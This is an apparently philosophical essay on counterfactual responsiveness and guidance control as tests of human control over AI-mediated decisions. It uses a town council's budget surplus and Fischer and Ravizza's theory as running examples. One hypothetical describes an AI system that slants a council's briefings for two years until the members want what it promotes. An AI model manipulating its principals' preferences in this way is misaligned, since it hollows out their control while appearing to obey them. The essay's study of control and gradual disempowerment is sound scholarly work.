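# Counterfactual responsiveness as a test of human control over AI-mediated decisions

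## What the test asks

The outcome of a decision is counterfactually responsive when it would have been suitably different if the people concerned had wanted something else or had different reasons. Philosophers have long used such conditions to say when a person acts freely or is responsible for an act. The same condition can serve as a test of human control over AI-mediated decisions, which an AI system advises on, prepares or takes on behalf of people. A person may be named as the decision-maker even when it is unclear whether they had any real control over the decision.

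### A council with a surplus

Suppose a seven-member town council has a budget surplus that it could spend on roads, clinics, schools or parks. It could give an AI system at least four different roles in the decision. The system could only inform, collecting traffic counts, clinic waiting times, class sizes and playground conditions for the members to consider before they debate and vote. It could recommend, also giving the members a ranking of the options before they vote. It could decide subject to veto, so that the money is paid out after fourteen days unless four members object. Or it could decide alone, and the members would learn from the minutes where the money went.

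The members' wishes can fail to affect the outcome when a system only informs them, and can determine it when a system decides alone, so this list is not a scale from full human control to none. If the informing system wrongly reports that the law bars every use of the money except roads, the members debate, vote and fund roads, and they would have done so whatever they had wanted. If the system that decides alone reads the members' rankings each morning and pays for whatever a majority puts first, a different majority would have brought a different result, even though no member does anything that day.

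On the simple test, only that difference matters, and people control a decision if and only if its outcome is counterfactually responsive to their preferences or reasons. A preference is what someone wants or ranks higher, whether or not it is well founded. A reason is a consideration that counts for or against an option, such as a cracked bridge, or one that a person acts on, such as a member's belief that the bridge has cracked. Preferences and reasons can favor different options. A system might move the money to roads when the bridge fails its inspection, while all seven members, who have not seen the inspection report, still want parks. For simplicity, let the council's preference be whatever at least four of the seven would vote for, and suppose there is always such a majority.

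Part of the test's ancestry lies in a debate about freedom. The economist Amartya Sen described an unconscious patient whose doctors withhold a treatment because the patient would have refused it, although they think this lowers the chance of recovery. Sen held that the doctors serve the patient's liberty, and the philosopher Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, defends him. Pettit separates direct control, where a person's choice determines what happens, from indirect control, where the person makes no choice but what he or she would have chosen determines it. If that is right, a council that lets a system decide alone has not lost control merely by doing so. (Fischer and Ravizza's "guidance control", a neighbouring idea, looks instead at the process from which a person acts.)

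### Nearby situations

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) contrasts two sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is not a counterfactual, and it is true because somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a counterfactual and, as far as anyone knows, false.

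Such statements express dependence well. Suzy throws a rock at a window while Billy ties his shoes, and the window shatters. The window would not have shattered without Suzy's throw, but it would have shattered even if Billy had left his shoes untied. The simple test checks whether the decision depends on the council's wishes in the way the shattering depends on Suzy's throw. Philosophers once hoped to define causation by this kind of dependence, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they now generally agree that the simple definition needs refinement. A definition of control with the same form may well have similar problems.

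Nobody can observe what would have happened, so there has to be some account of what makes a counterfactual true. Kment, in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, gives the received one. Take all the possible situations in which the "if" part holds, pick out those closest to the actual situation, and see whether the "then" part holds in every one of them. Closeness is a matter of similarity, with some respects of similarity weighing more than others (which ones is the subject of Kment's paper). For the council, write P(x) for "the council prefers x", F(x) for "x gets the money", and > for "if it were so that …, it would be so that …". In its strict form the test then consists of four conditionals:

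P(x) > F(x), for x = roads, clinics, schools, parks.

If the council prefers clinics and clinics get the money, the conditional for clinics is true, because the closest situation in which the council prefers clinics is the actual one. The result of the test then depends entirely on the other three conditionals, which concern options the council does not want.

Whether a counterfactual is true depends on what one holds fixed. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes there was oxygen in the room, and is false if one adds that there was none. Similarly, it can be true that roads would have got the money if the council had preferred roads, but false that they would have got it if the council had preferred roads and the regional government had frozen all road spending. The remote possibility of such a freeze does not refute the council's control in the ordinary case.

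Context can also change which situations count as close to the actual one. In an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, whether Caesar would have used the atom bomb or catapults in the Korean War depends on whether we are discussing his brutality or his weapons. Suppose the council wanted clinics in the spring, so it bought a system that can fund nothing else. If the members had changed their minds this morning, clinics would still have got the money, but if they had wanted roads since the spring, they would have bought a different system. They therefore controlled the purchase but do not control today's payment, and anyone who applies the test has to specify when the preferences change.

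### Signatures and lucky results

A common safeguard is to keep a "human in the loop", a person who has to approve the system's output before it takes effect. But a council's seven members might all sign whatever payments the system proposes. If they wanted roads and the system proposed clinics, they would sign for clinics, so on the simple test they control nothing. This behaviour is plausible, as *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) reports an experiment in which 45 of 60 people sent a letter that an AI had substituted for the faithful one.

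Signing without reading does not prove that council members lack control, either. They may have stopped reading because the proposals had matched their wishes for three years, and they may be ready to start again, and replace the system if necessary, if the proposals stopped matching. Pettit calls this "virtual" control, in which the members' preferences do not steer events from day to day but a departure from them would trigger a correction. This works only if something would alert the members, such as complaints from residents or an audit. Otherwise, they would not know to step in. An observer who only counts signatures cannot tell a council with this kind of control from one without it.

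A good outcome does not show that the council controls the decision, any more than a signature does. Suppose the system ignores the council and allocates the surplus by a fixed national formula, which this year happens to favour clinics, as the council does. Had the council wanted parks, clinics would still have got the money. Pettit holds that a person's preference is not in control if it merely happens to be satisfied, even routinely. It has to be satisfied because it is that person's preference. Ten years of lucky matches would not give the council control, though they would make it much harder for the council to notice that it had none.

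### Control as setting and getting goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from goals rather than counterfactuals. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. A goal here is a state of the world that someone desires, or a set of such states. Wanting to win a lottery doesn't give someone control of the draw, because nobody can win reliably without cheating. Nobody controls the sunrise either, because it happens without anyone's help. To achieve their goals, people need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with what happens in their environment, and helpers whose goals don't work against their own. People can have control in this sense without controlling the AI system itself, as long as they can still get the things they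 care about.

The simple test keeps the world as it is and changes what the council wants. Chin and colleagues mostly hold the goal fixed and ask whether the people who set it can reach it when circumstances work against them. Their definition therefore identifies failures that the test misses. A system that transfers the surplus to whichever use the council prefers passes the test even if the builder goes bankrupt and no clinic ever opens. Under their definition, which is based on setting and getting goals, the council controls the transfer but not the outcome it wanted the transfer to achieve.

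The definition also covers the forming of goals, where the simple test is of little use because it assumes that preferences already exist. Conditionals about a council's preferences will not show what is lost when the council is too divided to want anything, or when its members have deferred to the system for so long that they no longer form their own views. Chin and colleagues point out that this can happen with a human in the loop, and that it is most troublesome for high-level strategic goals, where a mistake may go unnoticed for years.

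The simple test is better, however, at exposing a council that has adapted to its system. Chin and colleagues write that an entity is in control if it only sets goals that its systems can reliably achieve. A council meets the literal condition once it has learned to ask for clinics every year because the system will never fund anything else. The clause about foregone conclusions helps if the system would have funded clinics even if the council had done nothing, but it helps less if the council must file a request each year and the contents of the request make no difference.

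Pettit takes an argument against accepting such cases from Sen and Isaiah Berlin. If getting what one wants were enough, a prisoner could become free by coming to want to stay in prison. He therefore requires that a person get A when they prefer A and B when they prefer B. Chin and colleagues require that people be able to set and re-set their goals, which presumably rules out the tame council, but only if being able to set a goal includes being able to achieve goals one does not actually have. That is a counterfactual condition, which the simple test makes explicit.

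### Whether handing over a decision loses control

The test is useful in a dispute about delegation that predates current AI systems. People adopt new technology to improve their control over a task, then fear that the machines are taking control away. Di Nucci (2020) named this pattern in *The Control Paradox*. One way to resolve the paradox is to separate levels of control. Chin and colleagues argue that people can give up control of a lower-level goal and keep, or even gain, control of a higher one. They give the example of a shepherd who uses a dog to move the flock without steering each sheep.

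The dispute is now about much larger handovers. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace them, without any system seizing power. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that the paper treats handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he calls very rough, he writes that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that aligned AI, roughly AI that does what people want, could do better on every count. He argues that it "could increase our effective control of the situation", and that refusing to hand over decisions might be a grave mistake.

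Davidson has a point by the simple test. Left to itself, the council may misread the figures and pay for a new clinic building when the shortage is of nurses, or it may quarrel until the surplus lapses. In either case, the council does not get what it wants. A system that worked out which of the four uses the members wanted and delivered it would make more of the conditionals true than the members could by themselves. Davidson is less careful about his standard, which is whether decisions are "good for humans, or what humans would have wanted". Only the second half of that phrase bears on control, because the national formula shows that a decision can be good for people who have no control over it.

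Kulveit replied under Davidson's post by asking whom a government's AI systems would be aligned to. If they serve the state as an institution, he argued, no human principal (the person or group on whose behalf a system acts) holds real power, and people "will just rubber-stamp". If they serve particular people, such as a president, a republic moves towards personal dictatorship. He added that formal authority can outlast real authority, as in Britain, where the tax office still collects revenue in the King's name but the King has very little say in it. Another commenter found the example weak because English kings did not lose their power imperceptibly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. Davidson asked why the officials in charge would not see the change coming and adjust the systems' goals.

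This part of the dispute is factual. It concerns whether the results would change if the people nominally in charge wanted something else, which is what the simple test checks. Kulveit's other argument is harder to handle. He wrote that economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, but culture largely determines them, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes preferences. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems that produce it. That may be true, but ownership by some people does not give everyone else control over what they come to want. If Kulveit is right, all four conditionals could be true of a council that had already lost control.

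### Two ways to err

People can fail the simple test even when they have control. Suppose the AI system only provides information, and the council members debate and choose clinics for their own reasons. Unknown to them, a regional ministry has placed a program in the payment software that would have sent the money to clinics if they had voted for anything else. Because they vote for clinics, the program never intervenes, and their deliberation and vote produce the result just as they would have without it. The council still fails the test, because clinics would have received the money even if the members had voted for roads.

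People can also pass the test without having control. Suppose the system has written the council members' briefings for two years, promoting parks and obscuring the clinic waiting lists, until five of the seven members want parks. It then asks them what they want and funds it. The council passes the test because the system would have funded clinics if the members had still wanted them, but they want parks because the system led them to.

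## Guidance control: acting from a mechanism that responds to reasons

A well-known example in the debate about moral responsibility resembles the case of a council that votes for clinics while a hidden program stands ready to overturn any other vote. Philosophers who otherwise disagreed widely about free will used to accept that a person is morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, called this the principle of alternate possibilities and argued that it is false. The principle matters to the debate about determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If determinism leaves nobody able to do otherwise, and responsibility requires that ability, then nobody is responsible for anything.

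### Frankfurt's case

Frankfurt starts with a case in which Jones has already decided to do something for his own reasons when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones is so stubborn that no threat could move him, the threat has not taken away any alternative. If terror drives his earlier decision out of his mind, he acts from fear alone and is not responsible. In a third version, the threat would have moved him if he had not already decided, but he acts only on his original reasons. Frankfurt holds that Jones is then as responsible as if nobody had threatened him, because coercion excuses people when it makes them act, and this threat did not.

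A critic can reply that Jones could still have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt therefore introduces Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain act, A, but prefers not to intervene unnecessarily. Black waits until Jones is about to decide. He will make Jones decide on A and do it only if he sees that Jones is going to decide on something else. Readers can choose Black's method, such as a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with the nerves, as long as they think it would leave Jones unable to do otherwise. Jones decides on A for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes.

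Black needs a way to know what Jones will decide. Frankfurt supposes that Jones's face has always twitched when he was about to choose one option and never when he was about to choose the other. A machine or a natural force could also play Black's part. Fischer (2012), in *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, traces the idea to John Locke, who described a man who willingly stays in a room without knowing that the door is locked.

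The argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Because Black stands ready, Jones cannot avoid doing A.
2. Black's readiness plays no part in bringing A about. Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons.
3. If a fact plays no part in explaining why someone acted, it has no bearing on whether that person is responsible for the act.
4. Without Black, Jones would have been responsible for A.

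It follows that Jones is responsible for A even though he could not have avoided it, so the principle is false.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Frankfurt defends by looking at how excuses work. When someone says "I couldn't have done anything else", we accept the excuse because we assume it explains the act. A person who offers it while knowing that he acted for different reasons is being disingenuous. Frankfurt therefore proposes a replacement principle, under which people are not responsible for what they did if they did it only because they could not have done otherwise.

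*Responsibility and Control* (Fischer, 1982) uses two drug addicts, both content to be addicts, to show why the word "only" matters. One takes the drug because he believes he could not resist the craving anyway. The other takes it because he likes it, and may not even know that he could not resist. On Fischer's reading, Frankfurt should excuse only the first addict. Don Locke had objected that a contented slave is still a slave. His objection has some force if the question is whether the addict is free, but less if the question is why he takes the drug.

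### Flickers of freedom and the dilemma

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that Jones has no alternative. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out the simplest objection, which is that Black has to detect some sign before he can intervene. Jones could have shown a different sign, so he had at least a thin alternative, which philosophers call a "flicker of freedom". Peter van Inwagen reached a similar conclusion from a theory of events. If events with different causes are different events, then an act caused by Black would not have been the act Jones actually performed. Jones could therefore have avoided the particular act he performed, although he could not have avoided an act of the same kind.

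Fischer doubts the theory of events, because the attack on Pearl Harbor would hardly have been a different attack if the emperor of Japan had ordered it in slightly different words. More importantly, he replies that van Inwagen confuses the possibility of something different happening with the ability to do something different. If Black had intervened, Jones would not have chosen anything through his own reasoning.

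In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) asks how an involuntary blush or a furrowed brow could make anyone responsible. William Rowe and R. Jay Wallace complained that he had just declared the inconvenient alternatives irrelevant. Fischer admits that he relies on intuition here, but he also offers an argument. If a man is not responsible because he has no alternatives, it is hard to believe that he would become responsible because he might have blushed and so prompted a neurosurgeon to take over his brain. The argument seems sound for blushes and twitches, but it does not help if Jones retains a more substantial alternative.

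Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet pressed an objection of that kind, now known as the dilemma defence. Suppose Jones shows the sign a moment before he chooses. If the sign does not guarantee the choice, Jones can show the sign for A and still begin to choose something else. Black is then too late to prevent that beginning, which is Jones's own act, unlike the involuntary sign on his face. If the sign does guarantee the choice, Black can rely on it, but then earlier events determined Jones's choice. Anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible, and Frankfurt cannot simply assume that he is.

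On the first horn, Fischer hopes that the "buffer zone" cases of David Hunt and Derk Pereboom succeed, though he has not argued that they do. In these cases, Jones would have to take some preliminary step, such as thinking seriously about the reasons against A, before he could choose anything else. Black watches for that step and intervenes as soon as Jones takes it. Nothing needs to determine whether Jones takes the step, and taking it is not yet choosing differently. A critic could still insist that thinking harder about one's reasons is a real alternative.

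He answers the other horn more fully by asking readers to accept, at first, only that if Jones is not responsible, the lack of alternatives is not the reason. Whether determinism undermines responsibility in some other way then needs a separate argument. This avoids assuming the conclusion, but it also means that Frankfurt's case alone no longer shows that Jones is responsible.

Fischer concedes that nobody has produced a case in which the agent uncontroversially both lacks alternatives and is responsible. By 2012, some journals had stopped accepting papers on the subject. He calls the position a stalemate, in which neither side has to give way to any example, and thinks it is still reasonable to reject the principle as part of a theory that works well as a whole. That seems fair. Because of the dilemma, the case can't refute someone who believes that determinism rules out responsibility.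 But the dilemma has much less force against someone who already thinks that people control many of their ordinary decisions whether or not determinism is true, since that person can allow Black a perfectly reliable sign.

### Steering without an alternative

If Jones is responsible for A, he presumably controlled it in some sense. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, explains which sense by imagining two cars. In an ordinary car, the driver turns the wheel right and the car goes right, but it would have gone left if he had turned the wheel left. The other car has a hidden fault that would make it veer right, exactly as it actually does, if he tried to steer in any other direction. He never tries, so the fault never affects anything. The driver guides both cars to the right in the same way, and Fischer calls this guidance control. He also has regulative control, the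 power to bring about any of two or more alternatives, but only in the ordinary car.

The simple test comes close to requiring regulative control, because it depends on whether something else would have happened if people had wanted it. Fischer thinks responsibility requires only guidance control. He thinks people overlook the difference because the two kinds of control nearly always occur together, except in cases like Frankfurt's. He also thinks we value acting responsibly as a kind of self-expression, which consists in making a statement rather than making a difference. For example, the faulty car's route expresses the driver's choice even though he makes no difference to where it goes.

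Counterfactuals have not disappeared from this account. For Fischer and his co-author Mark Ravizza, people have guidance control of an act if and only if the act comes from their own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. The mechanism is the process that actually produces the decision, and to call it responsive is to describe what it would do if the reasons were different. (For the consequences of an act, they add a condition on the process that leads from the act to its result.)

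Tests of guidance control differ from the simple test by holding constant the mechanism that actually produced the action. Fischer describes Matthew, who sees a child struggling in the sea, thinks for a moment, and jumps in to save the child. If he had considered walking on, irresistible guilt would have made him save the child anyway, so asking what he would have done if he had been inclined to leave tells us about his guilt. Fischer asks instead what Matthew's brief, guilt-free deliberation would have led him to do if he had had a good reason to stay on the beach, perhaps because a lifeguard had already reached the child. Overwhelming guilt is a different mechanism from that deliberation, as Black's interference is from Jones's ordinary thinking. The deliberation can be responsive to reasons even if guilt would have overridden it, just as salt is soluble even if its owner would coat it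 in wax whenever it came near water.

Frankfurt dismissed Jones's lack of alternatives because it did not explain his act, and what Matthew's deliberation would have done on another occasion may seem to explain just as little. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* answers this problem with David Lewis's view that we explain an event by giving information about its causal history. We give such information when we say that the process that produced an act responds to reasons, but not when we mention Black's unused plan, which caused nothing.

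### How responsive is responsive enough?

Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, the third chapter of their book *Responsibility and Control*, look for a standard that is neither too strict nor too lenient. Let M be the kind of mechanism that actually produced the act, and consider the possible situations in which M operates and there is sufficient reason to do something else. They distinguish three strengths of responsiveness:

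- Strong: in the closest of these situations, the agent recognises the reason, chooses accordingly and does otherwise.
- Weak: in at least one of these situations, with the laws of nature unchanged, the agent does otherwise for that reason.
- Moderate: the agent recognises such reasons, including some moral ones, across a range of these situations that forms an understandable pattern, and in at least one of them does otherwise for that reason.

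Suppose Ruth, one of the seven council members, votes for clinics because the waiting lists are long. She reads the figures and deliberates, and nobody interferes. In the closest situation where she would have had sufficient reason to vote for something else, a bridge has failed its inspection. Ruth would have read the inspection report and seen that the bridge should come first, but she would still have voted for clinics because she had promised her friends she would and could not face telling them otherwise. Her deliberation is therefore not strongly responsive to reasons.

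That can hardly show that she lacked control of her actual vote. The trouble with the strong condition is even clearer if the bridge really has failed. Ruth then votes for clinics against her better judgement, and the condition excuses her because she is weak-willed. It would also excuse anyone who recognises that an act is wrong and does it anyway, as long as they would do the same in the closest relevant situation. A theory of moral responsibility cannot excuse all of these people.

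Ruth easily meets the weak condition, because she would have voted for roads if the bridge had already collapsed, and one such situation is enough. But she would also meet it if she recognised a cost overrun of five million as a reason to drop the clinics but not an overrun of six million. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, give a similar example of someone who recognises that $5 million is too much for a concert ticket but would not recognise this at $6 million. They think we should not hold the buyer responsible for buying the ticket unless the buyer has an explanation that makes sense of the difference.

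Only the ordinary Ruth meets the moderate condition. She would recognise the failed inspection, the collapsed bridge, a shortage of nurses and a dangerous school roof as reasons to reconsider, and would generally see greater dangers as stronger reasons than smaller ones. She would also act on at least one of these reasons. The stranger Ruth would act on one too, but she does not recognise reasons in a pattern that anyone could understand.

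Fischer and Ravizza thus demand more of receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, than of reactivity, the capacity to act on them. They claim that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can turn one reason to do otherwise into action can do the same with any other. Because the collapsed bridge would have led Ruth to act differently, the same deliberation could have led her to do so after the failed inspection, and she is to blame if it did not. Receptivity is different, since people can be good at recognising some reasons and poor at recognising others.

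Fischer describes moderate responsiveness as weaker than strong responsiveness and stronger than weak. This ordering is not quite exact. The strong condition covers only the closest situation, so someone could respond perfectly there and still recognize reasons in a senseless pattern in more distant situations. Like the strong condition, the simple test covers the closest situations, but it does not require the same mechanism to operate in them.

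### Making a mechanism one's own

A responsive process gives a person guidance control only if it is also that person's own. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people make a kind of mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. Fischer gives three conditions for this. People must see themselves as the source of their behaviour, in the sense that their choices have effects in the world. They must accept that how they use this power makes them fair targets of what Peter Strawson called the reactive attitudes, such as gratitude and resentment. And they must base this view of themselves on appropriate evidence.

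People usually acquire the relevant beliefs gradually as they grow up, while others teach, praise and blame them. Ruth took responsibility for her ordinary deliberation long before she joined the council, and she does not have to do so again for each vote. Ownership therefore depends partly on a person's history. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer relies on this condition to explain why people are not responsible for what others directly manipulate them into doing.

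Alfred Mele objected to Fischer and Ravizza's account with the case of Phil, an otherwise normal, thoughtful adult who comes under the influence of the philosopher Ted Honderich and stops regarding himself as a fair target of the reactive attitudes. On their account, Phil is no longer responsible for what he does, although it would be surprising if people could escape responsibility by adopting a philosophical theory. Unlike a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken, Phil knows that his choices still take effect.

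Fischer is unsure what to say about Phil, but he is willing to drop the requirement that people accept the reactive attitudes. He admits that the remaining conditions would no longer capture what we ordinarily mean by taking responsibility. The loss seems small for control, because people's views about blame are relevant mainly to how others should treat them, whereas realising that their choices have effects is relevant to how they guide their conduct.

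### Fred, Tony and strange patterns

Mele's other case is harder to accommodate. Fred has such severe agoraphobia that he has not left his house for ten years, though he would run outside if it were on fire. He recognises plenty of reasons to go out and would act on one of them in at least one possible situation. By the published definition, his mechanism is therefore moderately responsive and he is responsible for staying at home. Mele thinks this result is wrong, and he seems right.

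Fischer replies that he could accept a stricter condition on reactivity. He imagines "spheres" of responsiveness around the actual situation, so that a response to a very remote incentive, such as a house fire, might not count. He does not say where the boundaries lie. He adds that reactivity could still be all of a piece, because someone who can react to any reason may find it very difficult to do so in a particular context. But if this difficulty excuses Fred, a single response in an extreme case can no longer show that people have the control that responsibility requires. Todd and Tognazzini note that several others, including Pereboom, Michael McKenna and Gary Watson, have criticised the claim that reactivity is all of a piece, and that Fischer has argued that his theory could survive without it. Mele's objection succeeds against the 1998 definition, and the proposed repair makes the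 theory more plausible but less exact.

Todd and Tognazzini's own counterexample concerns the recognition of reasons. Tony slaps you to amuse his friends. He can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, and he sometimes refrains for that reason. But, inexplicably, he cannot see your pain as a reason not to slap you, and he fails to see it in every possible situation in which his actual kind of mechanism operates. Fischer and Ravizza do not require a perfect pattern of recognition, so Tony seems to be moderately responsive. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not have recognised.

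Fischer and Ravizza could answer that a blind spot like this makes Tony's pattern impossible to understand. But then his mechanism is not receptive to reasons at all, and he is not responsible for slapping Jessica either, although he knows that her pain counts against it. Either way, the account is wrong about one of the slaps.

Todd and Tognazzini consider three ways to repair it. One is to say that receptivity, like reactivity, is all of a piece, but then nobody could be blind to a particular reason. Another, more modest proposal applies the claim only within types of reason. This has some appeal, since a friend who understands why he should have kept his promise to Jim can surely see why he should have kept one to Jill. But Tony might be blind to every reason that concerns pain and receptive to all others, and the problem would return whenever pain was the only reason against what he did.

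They prefer to add a condition about the actual reason. There must be some possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the same sufficient reason against the act is present, and the agent recognises it. Tony fails this condition when he slaps you but meets it when he slaps Jessica. The counterexample is good, but it requires only this addition to the theory. The addition also matters in more ordinary cases. If the only sufficient reason against clinics this year is the shortage of nurses, and Ruth could not have recognised it, her sensitivity to reasons about bridges and school roofs is irrelevant.

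David Zimmerman raised a more general problem about strange patterns of preference. He argued that Fischer and Ravizza cannot exclude them while saying so little about what is valuable and what people really have reason to do. Suppose a council member recognises every reason that concerns residents of streets whose names begin with a vowel, and no reason that concerns anybody else. This pattern is regular, and a stranger could learn to predict it, but the first letter of a street's name has nothing to do with whether its residents matter.

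To test whether a pattern is understandable, Fischer and Ravizza imagine a reasonable outsider interviewing the agent about different situations. That leaves the outsider to decide which considerations are reasons. Zimmerman's objection therefore stands, in the sense that the account needs a view about reasons that it doesn't supply. This gap may not matter much in practice when people agree about the reasons, as almost everyone would about the streets, but it matters more when they disagree.

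### Which mechanism?

Every version of responsiveness holds the actual kind of mechanism constant, but Fischer and Ravizza give no rule for deciding what kind it is. Suppose the bridge has failed its inspection and Ruth votes for clinics at the end of a six-hour meeting, too tired to take in the report in front of her. If the mechanism is her ordinary deliberation, it is responsive, since on most evenings she would have read and understood the report. If the mechanism is deliberation while exhausted, it may be almost completely unresponsive. The vote and the reasons are the same under both descriptions, but Ruth has guidance control only under the first.

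Other descriptions of the mechanism give absurd results. A mechanism described as "deliberation that overlooks the bridge report" could never respond to the report, so this description would excuse any oversight. "Whatever goes on in her brain" would include the effects of Black's potion, which would erase the distinction between Jones's own thinking and Black's interference. The right description must lie between these extremes, but the theory does not determine where. McKenna and others have raised this objection, and Fischer concedes that an explicit criterion is difficult to produce.

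Ginet suggested avoiding the problem by giving up mechanisms and asking instead whether the agent, with all the dispositions she actually had when she acted, would have recognised and acted on a suitable range of reasons. Jones passes this test because Black had not yet changed anything about him. Fischer finds the suggestion attractive but expects the same difficulty to return, because we would need to say what counts as part of how the agent actually was. For example, if Ruth's tiredness was part of how she actually was that evening, we hold it fixed and she may not be responsive. If it was a passing condition, we can imagine her without it.

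Fischer's main defence is that the vagueness may be harmless. People agree about which mechanism is at work in the clear cases, and a theory can reasonably be vague where its subject is vague. If we are unsure about the mechanism in exactly the cases where we are unsure about responsibility, the theory is as precise as it should be. This is a good answer for Frankfurt's own example, because nobody would mistake Black's interference for Jones's deliberation.

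It is less satisfactory when people disagree. Those who think Ruth was in control can describe her mechanism as deliberation, while those who think she was not can describe it as exhausted deliberation, and the account will support each side's existing view. This objection has done more lasting damage to guidance control than any other. Anyone who uses the account to settle a disputed case must first defend a description of the mechanism without relying on the verdict.

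## Meaningful human control: applying the idea to machines

Fischer and Ravizza's account concerns what goes on in one person's mind. When a council relies on an AI system, the process behind the decision includes seven people, the software and the firm that built it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) extends guidance control to such mixed processes, in order to give a definite meaning to "meaningful human control", a phrase that had become popular in arguments about weapons.

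### A phrase from the weapons debate

Article 36, a non-governmental organisation, introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) states that the concept was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons by 2014 but still has no universally accepted definition. Once launched, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

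Some critics of these weapons doubted that a robot could tell combatants from civilians or judge whether an attack was proportionate. Others thought it wrong in principle to let a machine decide who lives, however well it performed. Many also feared a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does what would count as a war crime and there is no one a court could fairly blame. The demand that humans keep meaningful control over lethal force reflected all these worries and won wide support, but it did not specify what engineers should build.

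Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven first argue that having a person present is not enough for meaningful human control, since that person's whole task might be to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. Even someone who makes a real difference to the result may lack meaningful control if they cannot respond properly under pressure or misjudge what the system can do. Naming a responsible officer in advance does not help either. Criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity, so punishing an officer who had none of these would be unfair, and a tribunal might refuse to do it.

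Existing proposals disagreed about how directly a human must be involved in each attack. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell wanted a human operator to decide on every attack shortly beforehand. Mark Roorda thought commanders could keep enough control by following NATO's targeting procedures when they chose where to send a weapon, even if nobody was involved at the moment of attack. For the council, Asaro and O'Connell's rule would mean a vote on every payment, while Roorda's would let the system decide alone as long as the members had chosen its task with care. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a controller can be far away in space and time, but their own two conditions lead them to reject his view that current procedures are enough.

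### Putting the machine inside the mechanism

They take guidance control as their model because it does not base responsibility on a power that only humans have. If it did, handing any part of a decision to a machine might end human responsibility for it. On Fischer and Ravizza's view, responsibility depends on whether the process that produces the act responds to reasons and belongs to the agent. Neither condition requires the whole process to take place in the agent's brain.

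Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven next treat the autonomous system as part of the decision mechanism through which people act. They support this with the idea, defended by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, that the human mind extends into its tools and surroundings. The council's mechanism includes the members, the software, the screens on which they read its output and the staff who run it. We can ask what this whole mechanism would have done if the reasons had been different, as we did with Ruth's deliberation.

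The step is easier to accept than the theory of mind they use to defend it. We can say that a hospital's admissions procedure responds to reasons, or fails to, without supposing that the hospital has a mind. But Fischer and Ravizza had no rule for describing the mechanism, and the step makes this problem worse because there are many more ways to describe a council with its software than to describe Ruth's thinking. If we describe the mechanism as "the system and the seven members", it might well have responded to a failed bridge inspection, because a member would have telephoned the firm, but if we describe it as "the system as it runs overnight", it would not have.

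In their view, control also depends on the machine's surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if the road authority gives such cars separate lanes. The car would still hit a cyclist who strayed in front of it, but the lanes make that situation more remote, so it matters less when assessing what the car would do in situations close to the actual one. This is a sensible way to make a machine safer, though someone who cares about what the car itself can recognise will think it has not improved.

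### Tracking: four conditionals about knowledge

The first of the two conditions, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick wanted to explain why a true belief held on good grounds can still fall short of knowledge.

In one example, you are watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final and go to make coffee when Federer is about to win. While you are out it starts to rain, and the BBC fills the time with last year's final between the same players. You return, see Federer serving for the match, switch off the television and conclude that he is this year's champion. Later, play resumes and he does win. Your belief is true, and you had good grounds for it, but you did not know it. Nozick's conditions for a person S to know that p, written with the same sign as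 the simple test, are:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. not-p > S does not believe that p.
4. p > S believes that p.

You fail the third condition, because you would have believed that Federer had won even if he had lost. The fourth condition adds something only if it covers a range of nearby situations in which p is true. If it covered only the closest one, it would follow from the first two conditions, because when p is actually true, the closest situation in which p holds is the actual one.

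Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the conditionals to a method, M, that a commander uses to find out whether there are children at a target. Let p be "there are children at the target". Then:

- (not-p, and the commander uses M) > M does not indicate that p.
- (p, and the commander uses M) > M indicates that p.

The account describes M as "believing" that p, but the argument does not require a machine to have beliefs. M could classify every target correctly while the commander never looked at the screen, so the account also requires the human agent's beliefs to track the facts when the agent uses the system.

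So far the conditionals describe a good instrument, and a good instrument can serve anybody. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore add that the system must track the moral reasons of the relevant people and carry them out. Suppose there turn out to be no children at the target, only young men carrying explosives. The commander's reasons are now different, and the system's behaviour should change to match. For the council, write R(x) for "the relevant human reasons favour x". The added requirement is

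R(x) > F(x), for x = roads, clinics, schools, parks,

which has the same form as the simple test but refers to reasons instead of preferences.

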